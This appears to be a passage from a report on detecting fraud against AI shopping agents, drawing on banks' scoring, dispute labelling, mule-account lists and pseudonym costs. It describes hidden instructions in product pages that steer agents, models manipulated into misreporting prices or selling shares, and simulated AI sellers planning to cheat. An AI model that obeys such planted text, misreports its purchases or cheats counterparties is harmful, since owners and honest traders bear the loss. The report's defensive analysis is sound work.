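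Often this isn't true. A customer on her first holiday in Portugal may set off the bank's alert because she has never paid there, and the shared flag because thieves often use cards abroad. If the shared flag appears on 15% of the genuine payments that have the bank's alert, instead of 3%, then 2,997 genuine payments and the same 120 frauds have both warnings. The chance of fraud is then only 3.8%, and the bank should approve the $100 payment. If the flag appears on 30% of those genuine payments, the chance of fraud stays at 2%, so the flag adds nothing.

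Stripe's engineers added an attribute to Radar's fraud model that recorded whether a shop was under a distributed fraud attack. It helped less than they had hoped because the model had already picked up the same patterns from other data. Since two warnings can reflect the same pattern, a bank can't simply multiply their strengths. It has to look at past payments that had both and count how many were fraudulent.

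Overlap might be an even bigger problem for operators of AI agents. If ten operators use the same language model to judge whether a seller looks suspicious, their ten warnings may all come from the same mistake.

### Which facts to score for an agent

Some researchers have begun to adapt these scores to agents. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) proposes adding the agent's identity, trustworthiness, spending limit and scope of authority to the usual data on amounts, timing and merchants. This could help catch an impostor or an agent that exceeds its limits.

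It would not help Maria, whose agent paid $95 for shoes it could have had for $70, because the agent was genuine and stayed within its limits. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* (2026), Donald Kossmann of Chargebacks911, a company that deals with payment disputes, describes this as a shift from stolen credentials to "intent drift". To detect it, a score would need facts about the deal itself:

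- The counterparty, meaning the seller or trader on the other side, and what other operators have reported about it.
- The item. Shops can already add their product catalogues and other data to custom versions of Radar. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, claims that early users detect at least 15% more fraud with no more false positives.
- The quoted price against a reference price. Stripe already treats luxury goods at unrealistically low prices as a sign of a fake shop, but an agent would need a warning about high prices too. A reference price is easy to find for new running shoes and much harder for a used lamp or a building job.
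- The sequence of offers. In the hotel money pump, only the order of the trades reveals the trick. A consortium with the sequences from 10,000 agents could see that one dealer keeps leading customers back to where they began.

Checking the counterparty's identity would not catch every fraud. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) is a test covering 20 kinds of fraud against agents that spend money, and in six of them the counterparty is who it claims to be. The test also sorts the frauds by where someone could observe them: in the agent's reasoning, in the messages it exchanges, in the payment system, at the counterparty, or at the person or firm the agent acts for. A widely used security scanner caught none of the four kinds that show up in the agent's reasoning, although it caught an ordinary jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules). Srivastava and Paul work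 for Gordon AI and released their own detector with the test, so they had some interest in showing that other tools fail.

Authorization messages usually leave out the goods and the rejected offers, so operators would have to send these facts to the consortium themselves. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* (2024) describes a precedent in card payments, where Mastercard scores payments that never pass through its network. The issuer sends Mastercard the payment's details, receives a score, decides whether to approve the payment and reports back if it declines. An agent consortium could work the same way without handling the money. However, Mastercard has issuers convert their data to the standard format for card messages, whereas none of the agent payment systems in use requires a record of the negotiation in any format.

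### Where the check has to sit

A card network scores a transaction after the buyer has chosen the goods and the shop has requested payment. This is early enough to stop a thief with a stolen card, but it may be too late to protect an agent, which could already have read a seller's hidden instructions or agreed to a bad price.

Some payment firms want to move control to an earlier point, before the agent buys anything. In ITWeb's *Fraudsters may target AI mandates as agentic commerce takes off*, Dewald Nolte of the authentication company Entersekt says that customers would approve a signed mandate, and the agent would later prove that each purchase falls within it. He accepts that an agent may do exactly what the system allows and still not do what the customer meant. He also expects fraudsters to talk people into granting powerful mandates.

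An operator should probably check twice. Maria's agent could look up the seller before reading its offers, since a hostile product description can do damage as soon as the model reads it. Once the terms were final, but before accepting them, the agent could send the consortium the model of shoe, the $95 price and the earlier offers. The consortium would return a score and a reason, such as "36% above the usual price", and the operator's software could refuse the purchase or ask Maria.

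The operator should run both checks in ordinary software outside the language model. Otherwise, a seller's hidden instructions could make the model skip a check or report a false price. Checking before payment matters even more with stablecoins, because a blockchain transfer has no dispute procedure.

### How long an agent can wait

Card networks need to answer in milliseconds because a shopper is waiting at the till. If Maria doesn't need her shoes today, her agent can wait an hour while the software looks up other prices or asks her a question.

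Waiting also lowers the threshold for declining a payment. If another shop sells the same shoes, wrongly refusing one seller might cost only 50 cents in delay and computing. With m = $0.50 and $100 at risk, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. The shared flag in the earlier example, which indicated a 1% chance of fraud and was too weak for a bank to act on, would now be reason enough to buy elsewhere. Weak warnings from other members could therefore be more useful to agents than to banks. But if every agent acted on such warnings, an honest seller with one mistaken flag could lose most of its customers, and no operator would bear that cost.

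When the trick takes only part of the price, A in the formula should be the likely loss. A dealer who runs the hotel loop once takes $3. With the same m, the threshold is 0.5/3.5, or 14%, so the operator needs much stronger evidence.

Some agents can't wait for a transaction to be checked. Prices may move while a trading agent waits, and a dishonest seller can deliberately set a short deadline. For an agent that makes 1,000 small purchases in a row, one-second checks would add about 17 minutes.

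For very small payments, the cost of checking is a bigger obstacle than the delay. Srivastava and Paul measured a median payment of $0.007, and one human review costs 143 times as much. Under the c/A rule the threshold would be 14,300%, so a review would not be worth doing even if the payment were certainly fraudulent. An automatic score at Lithic's price of $0.0025 would add more than a third to the payment. At a fraud rate of one in 1,000, the score would cost about 350 times the expected loss.

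For payments this small, it would make more sense to score a seller once or score a whole session. With the Machine Payments Protocol, for example, the operator could run the check when its agent locks up the deposit, rather than for each voucher.

### Without typing, devices or locations

Riskified's *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data* sorts the evidence in an online order into three types. Customer data includes the name, email and address. Order data covers the goods and payment type. Interaction data covers the buyer's location, device and behaviour on the site, and most of it disappears or becomes generic when an agent places the order.

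FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* adds that speed stops being a warning sign, because an authorized agent, unlike a person, can make hundreds of purchases in a few seconds. No one yet knows what normal agent behaviour looks like, because the data used to train today's models contains no agents. Riskified and FICO both sell fraud detection, so they may exaggerate the problem, but the basic point is hard to dispute.

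The one measurement of how much data is missing comes from Riskified's test of Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy goods inside ChatGPT. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* reports that 34% of the data fraud models typically use was missing, and that orders went through that a competent system should have declined. OpenAI has since scaled the feature back, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*, so the figure may not apply to newer ways of paying. Agents are also not the only cause of missing data. In The Paypers' *AI, agentic commerce and the future of fraud teams*, the head of fraud at the online marketplace Kinguin recalls that the industry removed fields from its checkout pages around 2019 and 2020 to make shopping easier.

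This loss would affect shops and their processors more than issuers, which never received most of the data. One Mastercard service condenses the shop's data into three bytes for the issuer. Mastercard's *Data Only Infographic* shows that these bytes contain a risk rating from 0 to 9 and a reason code. The card's payment history, a major part of the network's score, remains available when an agent pays.

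Some shared warnings could become misleading, however. When Radar blocks a stolen card at one shop, Stripe flags the device and internet address across its whole network. If agents for thousands of customers ran on the same company's servers and shared an address, one thief could get that address flagged for all of them.

Stripe now scores payments on its checkout pages for how likely it is that a malicious bot made them. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that in September 2026 banks including NatWest and Bank of America proposed mandatory disclosure when an AI agent is involved in a transaction. Disclosure would let networks keep separate histories for agents and people, and so learn what behaviour is normal for each.

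Losing these signals matters less to an operator worried about exploitation than to a shop. Typing rhythm and location help show whether the rightful cardholder is paying, but Maria's agent really was acting for Maria, and the problem was the seller. The operator can also keep a record that no bank has of its customers, covering everything the agent read and every offer it received before it paid. That record would include any hidden instructions, false award or circle of trades.

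Sharing those logs would also carry risks. Kossmann warns that shopping agents accumulate data on their customers' price sensitivity, suppliers and timing. A seller who got Maria's log would know that she was willing to pay $100.

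## How a loss is reported and what counts as one

Risk-scoring models learn from labels, which record whether a past payment was later found to be fraud. Many of these labels begin when a customer notices something wrong on a bank statement.

### From a complaint to a warning

Suppose Daniel buys seeds from a garden centre's website in March, and someone steals card numbers from the site. On 1 June a thief uses Daniel's number to buy a $100 coat. Daniel notices the charge on 9 June and calls his bank.

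The bank blocks the card and files a dispute. This can lead to a chargeback, which reverses the payment and moves the cost to another party. Each dispute carries a reason code, and the rules in Visa (2024) group these codes into fraud, authorization problems, processing errors and consumer disputes. Daniel's code is 10.4, for fraud in a payment where the shop never saw the card. Customers usually have 120 days to dispute a payment, and each stage of response then has a limit of 30 days, according to *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a firm that helps shops fight chargebacks.

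The bank also has to send the network a fraud report, separate from the dispute. Kern, in *The importance of reporting your cardholders’ debit card fraud*, sets out the rules for banks that use the American debit network SHAZAM. Visa wants confirmed fraud reported within 60 days of the payment or, if the customer complains later than that, within 30 days of the complaint. Daniel's bank therefore has until 31 July. Mastercard requires a report even when the bank has no right to a chargeback, but it states no deadline. Kern notes that marking a payment as fraud in the bank's own detection software doesn't count as reporting it to the network.

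With enough reports, the network can run a common-point-of-purchase search, which looks for the place where thieves got the card numbers. Suppose banks report fraud on 200 cards, and the network finds that in the previous months 150 of them were used at a large supermarket chain and 130 at a garden centre. If 70% of all cards are used at the supermarket, about 140 of any 200 cards would have been used there anyway, so 150 is close to normal. If only 1% of all cards are used at the garden centre, the normal number is two, so the garden centre is almost certainly the source. If all 130 purchases there fall between 3 and 19 March, the thief was probably collecting numbers around that time.

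The network can then list every card used there between those dates. If there were 9,000 and the thieves have so far used 130, the banks that issued the other 8,870 can replace them or watch them closely. The sooner the network finds the source, the more cards the banks can protect. *BreachRadar* (2020) describes a program that automates the search. When thieves had used only 10% of the stolen cards, the program found more than 90% of the real sources of stolen data, and more than 90% of the places it named were real sources.

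Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) gives the garden centre three calendar days to tell Visa once it has reason to suspect a theft, and three more to send an incident report. Within three days of discovering the theft or working out its dates, it must also send Visa all the card numbers at risk, in a text file with one number per row, along with the dates and the kinds of data exposed. Visa can make the shop hire an approved forensic investigator, for example if a common-point-of-purchase search has linked fraud to the shop. If the investigation takes longer than four months, Visa may charge a small merchant a fee of $3,000, or a large one $10,000 a month.

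The coat also becomes a training example. The model had counted the payment as genuine since 1 June, and the new label corrects it.

### How late the labels arrive

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a real detection system took to block defrauded cards. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. A bank that retrained its model every night would therefore count as honest about 700 of every 1,000 cards first defrauded the day before.

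Waiting for better labels also has a drawback, because a model with late labels can't learn the newest fraud patterns. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) makes this point and proposes using the incomplete labels from recent periods to predict what the next period will be like. Later transactions on the card are another source of early evidence. In the 2022 measurements, more than 90% of defrauded accounts had at least one further transaction within a day, long before most customers had complained.

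A bigger difficulty is that some payments never get a label. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators have time to check only some of the flagged payments. For unflagged payments, the bank relies on customers to report fraud, and some customers rarely read their statements.

The bank may also never find out that a payment it declined was genuine if the customer uses another card instead. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), delay alone only makes a measurement of accuracy out of date. The measurement becomes biased when the model's decision, or the true answer, affects which labels arrive. Auditing a random sample of cases is one way to get labels that don't depend on the model, which will be important for agents.

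### When the customer approved the payment

Daniel's label is reliable because he knows that he didn't buy the coat. In push payment fraud, the victim did make the payment, so the customer who moved £9,000 to a "safe account" will recognise the transfer on her statement. She might realise within an hour that she was defrauded, but somebody who sends money to an invented fiancé might take months, and might then be too embarrassed to tell the bank.

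Even when a customer complains promptly, the bank may find it hard to decide whether the loss was fraud. If a customer pays a builder £3,000 and no work follows, the builder may be a thief or may have gone bankrupt, and the payment looks the same in both cases. Help Net Security's *The future of payment fraud could be automated* (2026) reports that criminals are looking for ways to make it seem that a customer authorized a payment when she didn't, so some thefts could also be mislabeled.

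Published fraud rates have the same weakness. Zelle's parent company says that 99.95% of transactions have no reported fraud, which leaves one in 2,000. *The fraud scorecard problem* (Ciobanu, 2026) argues that figures like this can be true without showing whether a bank is getting better at stopping fraud. A drop in reports could mean fewer scams, or just fewer victims reporting them.

### One fraud under four names

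Suppose a criminal breaks into a supplier's email account and sends its customers an invoice with his own bank details. One bank might file the loss as business email compromise, and others as account takeover, vendor impersonation or push payment fraud. OrboGraph's *X9’s New Payment Fraud Forum Takes Aim at Fragmented Fraud Data*, a blog post from a check-fraud software vendor, lists these four names for a single event. If four banks have 25 such losses each, and each bank uses a different name, their pooled data will show four small problems instead of one with 100 cases.

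Pooled data becomes even less reliable when banks disagree about which losses count as fraud. Suppose two banks with identical customers each have a million payments, including 1,000 thefts and 500 scams in which the customer approved the payment. Bank A labels only the thefts as fraud, and Bank B labels both. In their pooled records, half of the 1,000 scams are marked as genuine payments. A model trained on those records will give a pattern that occurs only in scams a 50% chance of being fraud, when it should be 100%. It will also wrongly learn that Bank B's customers are 50% riskier than Bank A's.

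Kern reports that since October 2025, Visa's reporting rule has covered declined and zero-dollar payments, while Mastercard's covers only payments that went through and settled. If a thief tests 200 cards and 150 are declined, Visa's rule covers all 200 attempts and Mastercard's covers at most 50.

In 2026 X9, a committee that develops standards for the American financial industry, announced a Payment Fraud Forum to address gaps in how the industry describes, categorizes and reports fraud. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (August 2026) says the industry has plenty of fraud data but doesn't agree on what the data means. The forum is free and open to organizations that don't belong to X9. Glenbrook's *New X9 Payment Fraud Forum Kicks Off September 10* says it will meet online every month.

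Agreement will probably take a while. An earlier X9 forum dealt only with check fraud, yet its more than 100 members worked through 2025 and into 2026 on a single report.

The United States also has a common vocabulary for fraud. The Federal Reserve's FraudClassifier, released in 2020, classifies each fraud through a series of questions, including whether the account holder authorized the payment. A companion for scams followed in 2024. But the Federal Reserve does not intend the FraudClassifier to create a mandate or reporting requirement, so a bank can use it, change it or ignore it. The Federal Reserve reports that adoption is growing, but the standards body X9 sees gaps. A consortium can do better by requiring members to use its definitions.

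### When nobody complains

AI agents make the problem of missing complaints much worse. Maria, for example, paid $95 for shoes that another shop was selling for $70, and she has no reason to find that out. A consortium of operators would have to search for such losses, and it could combine several methods.

**Complaints from owners.** Owners will notice if goods never arrive or if the agent buys something they didn't want. They may also blame the agent for purchases they regret. The *US Payments Forum Spring Market Snapshot* (2026) describes a meeting where many attendees expected a wave of chargebacks from users accusing agents of making purchases without approval. Members agreed the industry needs better ways to record what the customer intended. With a record like Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, an operator could check many such complaints against the original instructions.

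The operator audits a random sample of past purchases by comparing each price with what other shops charged that day. It also checks whether the agent ended up with the same thing it started with but less money, because a price comparison would miss the hotel money pump, in which every room might be fairly priced.

Suppose the hotel dealer cheats 10,000 agents out of $3 each, among a million deals. If an operator's agent was cheated once and the operator audits 1% of its deals, it has a 1% chance of picking that deal. Even then, it sees only one strange sequence. If all operators audit 1% and pool the results, they will find about 100 loops, all with the same dealer. At $1 each, the 10,000 reviews cost $10,000, while the dealer took $30,000. Software could do most of the reviews for much less.

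Because the sample is random, it includes deals that nobody thought suspicious, which avoids the bias of checking only flagged payments. The labels are still rough, because a buyer may have paid more for next-day delivery or easier returns, and some goods have no reliable reference price.

In a **replay**, the operator runs a copy of the agent on the same offers in a different order. Suppose Maria's agent had offers of $95, $82 and $70. Across the six possible orders, an agent that always takes the first offer will pay each price twice and spend $82.33 on average, while one that compares them properly will pay $70 every time. This is a realistic flaw, since every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first offer.

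A replay can also show why a loss happened. If the operator deletes a strange passage from a product page and the agent then stops choosing that product, the passage was probably the cause. One run isn't enough, because a model's behavior varies. GPT-5.6 Luna sold its shares after a false headline in 77% of cases, so a single run would sometimes make it seem immune. Running each of the six orders five times would take 30 runs for one pair of shoes, which is too many for every purchase but reasonable for those an audit has flagged.

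Replays work badly for haggling because, if the copy asks a different question, the operator cannot know how the seller would have answered. Replays also become impossible once the company behind the model withdraws or changes it.

Once the operators have found 100 overcharged agents, they can run a version of the common-point-of-purchase search. If 90 of the agents dealt with one seller who handles 1% of all trades, that seller is the likely cause. If 95 of them run on a language model that powers only 30% of agents, the model probably has a weakness that several sellers may be using.

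### Where to draw the line

Operators also have to decide which of these losses to report, since much exploitation is legal. Card networks offer little guidance. Visa's rules treat taking payment and sending nothing as a consumer dispute rather than fraud, and they do the same for counterfeit goods and misrepresentation. None of the nine headings under consumer disputes covers an honest seller who charged too much.

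A consortium could choose between at least three definitions of a reportable event:

- Deception: the other party lied, hid something important or broke the law.
- Overpayment: the agent did worse than a reference price.
- Plain offer: the agent would refuse the deal if someone described the whole of it in one honest sentence.

To apply the third definition, the operator replays the deal as a single offer that states what the agent gives and gets, without any tricks, and checks several times whether the agent accepts. The table applies each definition to four cases.

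| Case | Deception | Overpayment | Plain offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake shop takes $100 for shoes and sends nothing | Report | Report | Report |
| A product page hides an instruction to buy, but the shoes are real and fairly priced | Probably report | Ignore | Report, if the agent chooses differently without the instruction |
| A dealer runs the hotel money pump and takes $3 | Ignore | Ignore, unless the rule counts fees as well as prices | Report |
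| A seller refuses to go below $95 for shoes that cost $70 elsewhere | Ignore | Report | Ignore |

The deception rule is the easiest to defend to a seller who objects, and members would rarely accuse an honest seller under it. However, it lets the hotel dealer move on to another 10,000 agents without being reported. No police force or bank will stop him either, so a warning from other operators may be the only protection. Hidden instructions are also hard to classify under this rule, because it is debatable whether a line addressed to software deceives the customer.

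The overpayment rule flags sellers who are merely expensive or good at bargaining. If 5% of a million ordinary purchases cost noticeably more than the reference price, members would file 50,000 reports, most of them about sellers who did nothing wrong. Members would also tell one another what they paid each seller, and a group of buyers who agree on which prices are acceptable could breach competition law. The rule would miss hidden instructions that haven't yet caused a loss, even though a seller who uses them to steer agents towards good shoes could later use them to sell bad ones.

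The plain-offer rule seems the best of the three. No agent would pay $100 for nothing or $3 for a room it already had. The rule also works if the dealer stops early to avoid suspicion. After two trades, the travel program has given up the Alder and $2 and holds the Birch. It prefers the Alder to the Birch, so it would refuse that exchange as a single offer. After one trade, it holds the Cedar, which it prefers to the Alder, so there is nothing to report. Maria's agent would agree again to pay $95 for the shoes, because that is within her limit, so the rule doesn't count her purchase as a loss. The seller didn't have to mention that a rival charged less.

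This rule has drawbacks too. It requires a complete log and several replays, which makes little sense for a payment of less than a cent unless the operator tests a whole session at once. It also relies on the agent's own judgment, so an agent that would accept a terrible deal even when it was described plainly would generate no report.

Some losses come from a flaw in the model rather than clear wrongdoing by the seller. For example, a contractor might know that many models favour the first offer, and so always reply first with a mediocre price. A replay would show that the order decided the outcome, but the agent would accept the plain offer, so the rule would not count the loss against the contractor. That seems right, since replying quickly isn't wrong, and plenty of contractors do it without any knowledge of AI models. Other operators would still want to know about the weakness, so the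 consortium could accept a second kind of report that names the model and the flaw but not the seller, such as "took the first of three offers in 28 of 30 replays". An operator could then shuffle the offers before its agent reads them. Visa similarly keeps incident reports on data thefts confidential but may use them in anonymous form for security alerts.

Operators should also report failed tricks, as with Visa's rule on declined payments. An operator whose agent ignores a hidden instruction loses nothing, but it can warn operators with weaker models before they lose money. Sixty days would be too slow for these warnings, because a dealer's software can try a trick on thousands of agents in an afternoon. The evidence is already in a log, so an operator's software could send the report within minutes.

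Members will disagree about borderline cases, as banks do. The consortium can limit the damage by collecting facts rather than verdicts, much as users of the FraudClassifier answer questions before it assigns a category. Each report would record whether the goods arrived, whether they matched the description, whether the page contained text that a human reader could not see, what the agent held before and after, and how often it refused the plain offer. A strict operator could then avoid every seller with even one bad answer, while a relaxed one could avoid only the fake shops. Both could train models on the same records without repeating the mistake of Banks A and B. However, these reports would be longer than a list of card numbers and would reveal more about the customer.

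## Shared lists of mule accounts and merchants, and the problem of cheap identities

A loss report helps other members only if they can recognise the culprit, so banks and card networks keep shared lists of people, accounts and shops. The lists work because a bank customer with a bad record can't easily get a new identity, but a cheat in a market of AI agents may be able to get one for a couple of cents.

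### Listing a person

The British non-profit Cifas runs the National Fraud Database for more than 750 members. *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD) and money mule account* (2025), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, examines how banks use the database. Suppose the mule at Bank B who received the £9,000 in the "safe account" scam is named Owen.

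1. Bank A tells Bank B that the £9,000 came from a scam. Bank B checks how quickly the money left Owen's account and asks him to explain.
2. Bank B closes the account. If it can also prove that Owen knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime, it files his details in the database.
3. Owen applies for an account at Bank E, which searches the database and finds him. Bank E doesn't refuse him automatically. Its staff assess his application individually.
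4. The entry expires after six years. Owen can dispute it earlier, first with Bank B and then with Cifas.

The entry describes Owen himself, so he can't escape it by opening a different kind of account or switching banks. The consequences for him are serious, which is one reason members need good evidence before they file.

### Why most mules never reach the database

Between January 2022 and September 2023, 25 firms closed the accounts of 194,084 money mules but reported only 37% of them, about 72,000, to the database. The other 122,000 could apply to another bank with a clean record.

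Firms of similar size behaved very differently. Some reported more than 66% of the mules they removed, and one reported 6%. The FCA studied cases at 13 firms and found several reasons:

- Firms struggled to prove that a customer had taken part knowingly, and some mules really are dupes.
- Some banks that had sent the stolen money answered requests for evidence late or not at all.
- Some firms had blanket policies against filing attempted frauds, small losses or customers of certain ages. Others left out mules who received the money from another mule. Under that last policy, nobody would list the mules at Banks C and D.
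- In many cases the firm gave no reason.

In nearly a third of the unreported cases it reviewed, the FCA thought the evidence was good enough to file. If that share held for all 122,000, almost 40,000 entries would be missing despite sufficient evidence, but the FCA reviewed only a selection of cases.

Banks also made poor use of the entries they had. Only one firm kept checking its existing customers against the database in real time. If Owen had opened accounts at Banks B and E in the same week, staff at Bank E would probably not have seen Bank B's report. In one case, a firm overlooked a new entry about its own customer for more than two years.

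A search at account opening can't find a first-time mule at all, because nobody has reported him yet.

### Chasing money that moves in minutes

The FCA found that mules often pass stolen money on within minutes of receiving it, but a database entry can be made only after a complaint, an investigation and enough proof. The entry can keep Owen from getting his next account, but it can't recover the £9,000. The FCA's *Proceeds of fraud* (2023) also criticised firms for reporting mules late, which delays the warning to others.

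New Zealand's banks have built a faster list, the Fraud Intelligence Exchange, which contains accounts instead of people. The New Zealand Banking Association's *Banks accelerate crackdown on mule scammers* (2025) announced it on 17 November, and GetVerified, a company the banks set up, provides the technology. When one bank identifies a mule account, it tells the others, so that they can freeze the money before it moves again or warn a customer who is about to pay a suspicious account. In the £9,000 example, an exchange like this might let Banks C and D freeze the two smaller sums before other mules withdrew them.

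*More than 5000 'mule' bank accounts identified in NZ* (Tibshraeny, 2026) reports that the exchange flagged more than 5,000 accounts in nine months. Roger Beaumont, chief executive of the New Zealand Banking Association, didn't know how many people were behind them, or how many of those people knew what their accounts were for. The banks decide case by case whether to freeze the funds or close the account. Banks can act on weaker evidence with an account-based list because a freeze is easier to undo than a six-year record. The association's *Banks roll out more scam prevention technology* says thousands of shared cases had already recovered or saved millions of dollars, but gives no breakdown.

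Even this exchange may be too slow if it has to wait for a victim to complain, so India's MuleHunter.AI looks for mules before anyone does. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), a subsidiary of India's central bank, developed the tool, and the bank's governor announced it in December 2024 (RBIH, 2025). According to Outlook Business's *RBI Launches MuleHunter.ai*, the tool searches banks' transaction data for 19 patterns of mule behaviour.

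According to Rediff's *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (2026), the bank's finding then goes into a shared registry that six banks had connected to by June 2026. When someone applies for an account at another bank, that bank can check the registry for the name and examine the application more closely if it appears. A second phase will rate the payer and the payee as low, medium or high risk. A bank could then let a low-risk payment through at once, delay a medium-risk one and investigate a high-risk one.

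India's police run a much bigger list, the Suspect Registry. The Tribune's *Fraudsters increasingly using India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* (2026) reports that by the end of January 2026 the registry had shared details of about 2.7 million accounts that received stolen money directly from victims. The government credits it with preventing transactions worth more than 95 billion rupees. In May 2026 the police agreed to feed the registry's data into the Reserve Bank hub's detection system, according to ETV Bharat's *Amit Shah Says AI Will Help Detect ‘Mule Accounts’* (2026).

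Criminals are adapting by letting mule accounts age before they use them. *The evolution of fraud intelligence sharing* (Ciobanu, 2026) cites figures from the software vendor NICE Actimize: in 2025, 38% of attempted frauds sent money to an account that the victim's bank had seen before, up from 28% in 2022. A bank that trusts familiar accounts will therefore miss many mules unless another bank tells it about them. *BioCatch supports new intelligence-sharing network for four biggest NZ banks* (Biometric Update, November 2026) reported that New Zealand's four largest banks had joined a network that will check the receiving account before any money moves, though it was still months from operating.

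### Listing a shop and its owners

Card networks have a separate list for merchants. When an acquirer ends a merchant's contract because of fraud, money laundering or too many chargebacks, Mastercard requires it to add the merchant to a list called MATCH, formerly the Terminated Merchant File. Chargebacks usually count as too many if they exceed 1% of the merchant's sales in a month and total at least $5,000. The acquirer files a reason code, the business's name and address, and details of its principal owners.

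Any acquirer has to search the list before it signs up a new shop. It may still accept a shop that matches an entry, but many acquirers refuse. The search covers owners too, so if Alpha Coats loses its contract and the same man applies as Beta Coats, the new acquirer can still find him. An entry lasts five years, and the shop usually can't remove it. The acquirer that filed the entry can remove it if it made a mistake, so a wrongly listed shop depends on the company that dropped it. Mastercard doesn't check whether the entries are accurate.

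| List | What an entry describes | When members check it | What a match leads to | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Fraud Database | A person | Mostly when someone applies for an account | Individual assessment | After six years, or a successful dispute |
| Fraud Intelligence Exchange | A bank account | When a bank reports a scam, or before a payment | Freeze, warning or closure | Stops mattering once the bank closes the account |
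| MATCH | A business and its owners | When a shop applies to an acquirer | Usually refusal or a closer look | After five years, or if the acquirer corrects an error |

### What a checked identity costs

All three lists rely on existing identity checks. Banks have to identify their customers, and acquirers have to identify the shops they bring into the network. Owen can get a new phone number and email address in minutes, but he needs another person's documents to open an account under another name.

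Some criminals buy such identities. Beaumont says scammers offer former international students "a couple of hundred bucks" for bank accounts they no longer need. Others create them. New Zealand Police's *Investigation busts facilitators enabling hundreds of millions in financial crime* (2026) alleges that a syndicate registered companies with imported Chinese passports, opened bank accounts with the driving licences of people who had overstayed their visas, and sold the companies and accounts to money launderers. The police say the alleged ringleader received more than $2 million for setting up the companies.

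A new checked identity therefore costs at least a few hundred dollars, and the fraudster has to find somebody to sell it. This is cheap compared with a £9,000 theft, but at NZ$200 each, replacing 5,000 flagged accounts would cost NZ$1 million, and some of the sellers might talk to the police.

### When a new name costs two cents

A seller that takes stablecoin payments through x402 needs only a blockchain address, which its software can create instantly and at almost no cost. Circle, the company that issues the stablecoin USDC, puts the average fee for settling an x402 payment at $0.017. Replacing 5,000 flagged addresses and settling one payment through each would therefore cost $85.

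This matters because AI sellers may well use the opportunity, as most of those in Lei and colleagues' simulated market planned to do.

If sellers can easily change names, a blacklist can also end up blocking only honest businesses. Suppose a consortium lists 100 sellers, of which 95 are cheats and five are honest businesses reported by mistake. The cheats change their names the next day, but the honest businesses keep theirs because they have regular customers and reputations. After that, the only sellers agents refuse because of the list are the five honest ones.

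Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick worked out the wider consequences in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If people can change their names for free, a market can't safely treat newcomers as well as established traders, because cheats would return as newcomers after each theft. Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues", for example by accepting worse terms until they have built up a record. Honest newcomers have to do this too, since nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

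The payoffs in Lei and colleagues' market show how large the dues must be. An honest sale earned the seller $4 and a dishonest one $6. If buyers treat all names alike, a seller who cheats and then changes his name earns $6 every time. If buyers demand a $3 discount on the first sale under any new name, he earns only $3 each time, which is less than he would earn from an honest sale under an established name.

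- The serial cheat makes only first sales, so he earns $3 each time.
- The honest seller earns $1 on his first sale and $4 on each later one. By the fourth sale he has earned $13 and the cheat $12.

In the long run, honesty earns a seller more than cheating if the discount is above $2, the extra profit from cheating, and less if it is below. But the discount also turns away honest sellers who expect to make only one or two sales.

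Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which works like dues but shuts out honest people who can't afford it. The other is an intermediary that gives each person one name for life in a given market. With the right encryption, the intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom, but it still has to know that each applicant is a different person. That requires the kind of identity check that open agent markets lack.

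### One last theft

Dues deter sellers who cheat straight away, but a patient seller can build a good record honestly and then use it to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models that choice.

The seller's average rating, F, and the maturity of its record, M, determine how much business it gets. Both range from 0 to 1, and M measures how much recent evidence supports the rating. In Gatta and colleagues' calculations, the seller gets a share √(F × M) of the maximum possible business, so a seller with a perfect rating but a maturity of only 0.01 gets 10% of the maximum.

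In each period, the seller has two options:

- **Honest service.** It earns a fee on its business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which raises its future rating.
- **One last theft.** It takes a large share of the money that customers have entrusted to it, loses any deposit and pays a reset cost to get back into business. It then starts again with almost no reputation.

The seller compares all the future earnings from each option. For simplicity, suppose reputation changes so slowly that the seller's business stays the same from week to week. With Gatta and colleagues' baseline figures, converted into dollars, the seller handles $1,000 a week and earns a 6% fee, or $60. It could steal 70%, or $700. After a theft, it would get only $10 of business a week under its new name. It values a dollar next week at 90 cents today, a dollar in two weeks at 81 cents, and so on.

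Honest service is then worth $60 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $600. The value of a theft depends on the reset cost and the deposit. In the last two rows, locking up the deposit costs the seller 3% of its value each week.

| Reset cost | Deposit | Value of honest service | Value of theft | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | $600 | $763 | Steal |
| $50 | None | $600 | $655 | Steal |
| $200 | None | $600 | $505 | Stay honest |
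| $50 | $100 | $570 | $555 | Stay honest |
| $50 | $200 | $540 | $455 | Stay honest |

If new names are free, the seller steals, restarts under a new name and steals again. A reset cost of $200, about what a scammer pays for a student's bank account, would keep this seller honest. But the reset cost has to grow with the business because, at these figures, each extra $100 of weekly business adds $70 to the value of a theft and only $60 to the value of honesty. A $200 reset cost stops deterring theft once the seller handles about $1,950 a week, and a $50 one at about $450. So a seller might behave honestly while small and steal once it becomes popular.

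The result depends heavily on how much the seller values future income. If it valued next week's dollar at 95 cents instead of 90, honest service would be worth $1,200, and a theft with a $50 reset cost would be worth $661. In that case, a better reputation would give the seller more reason to stay honest.

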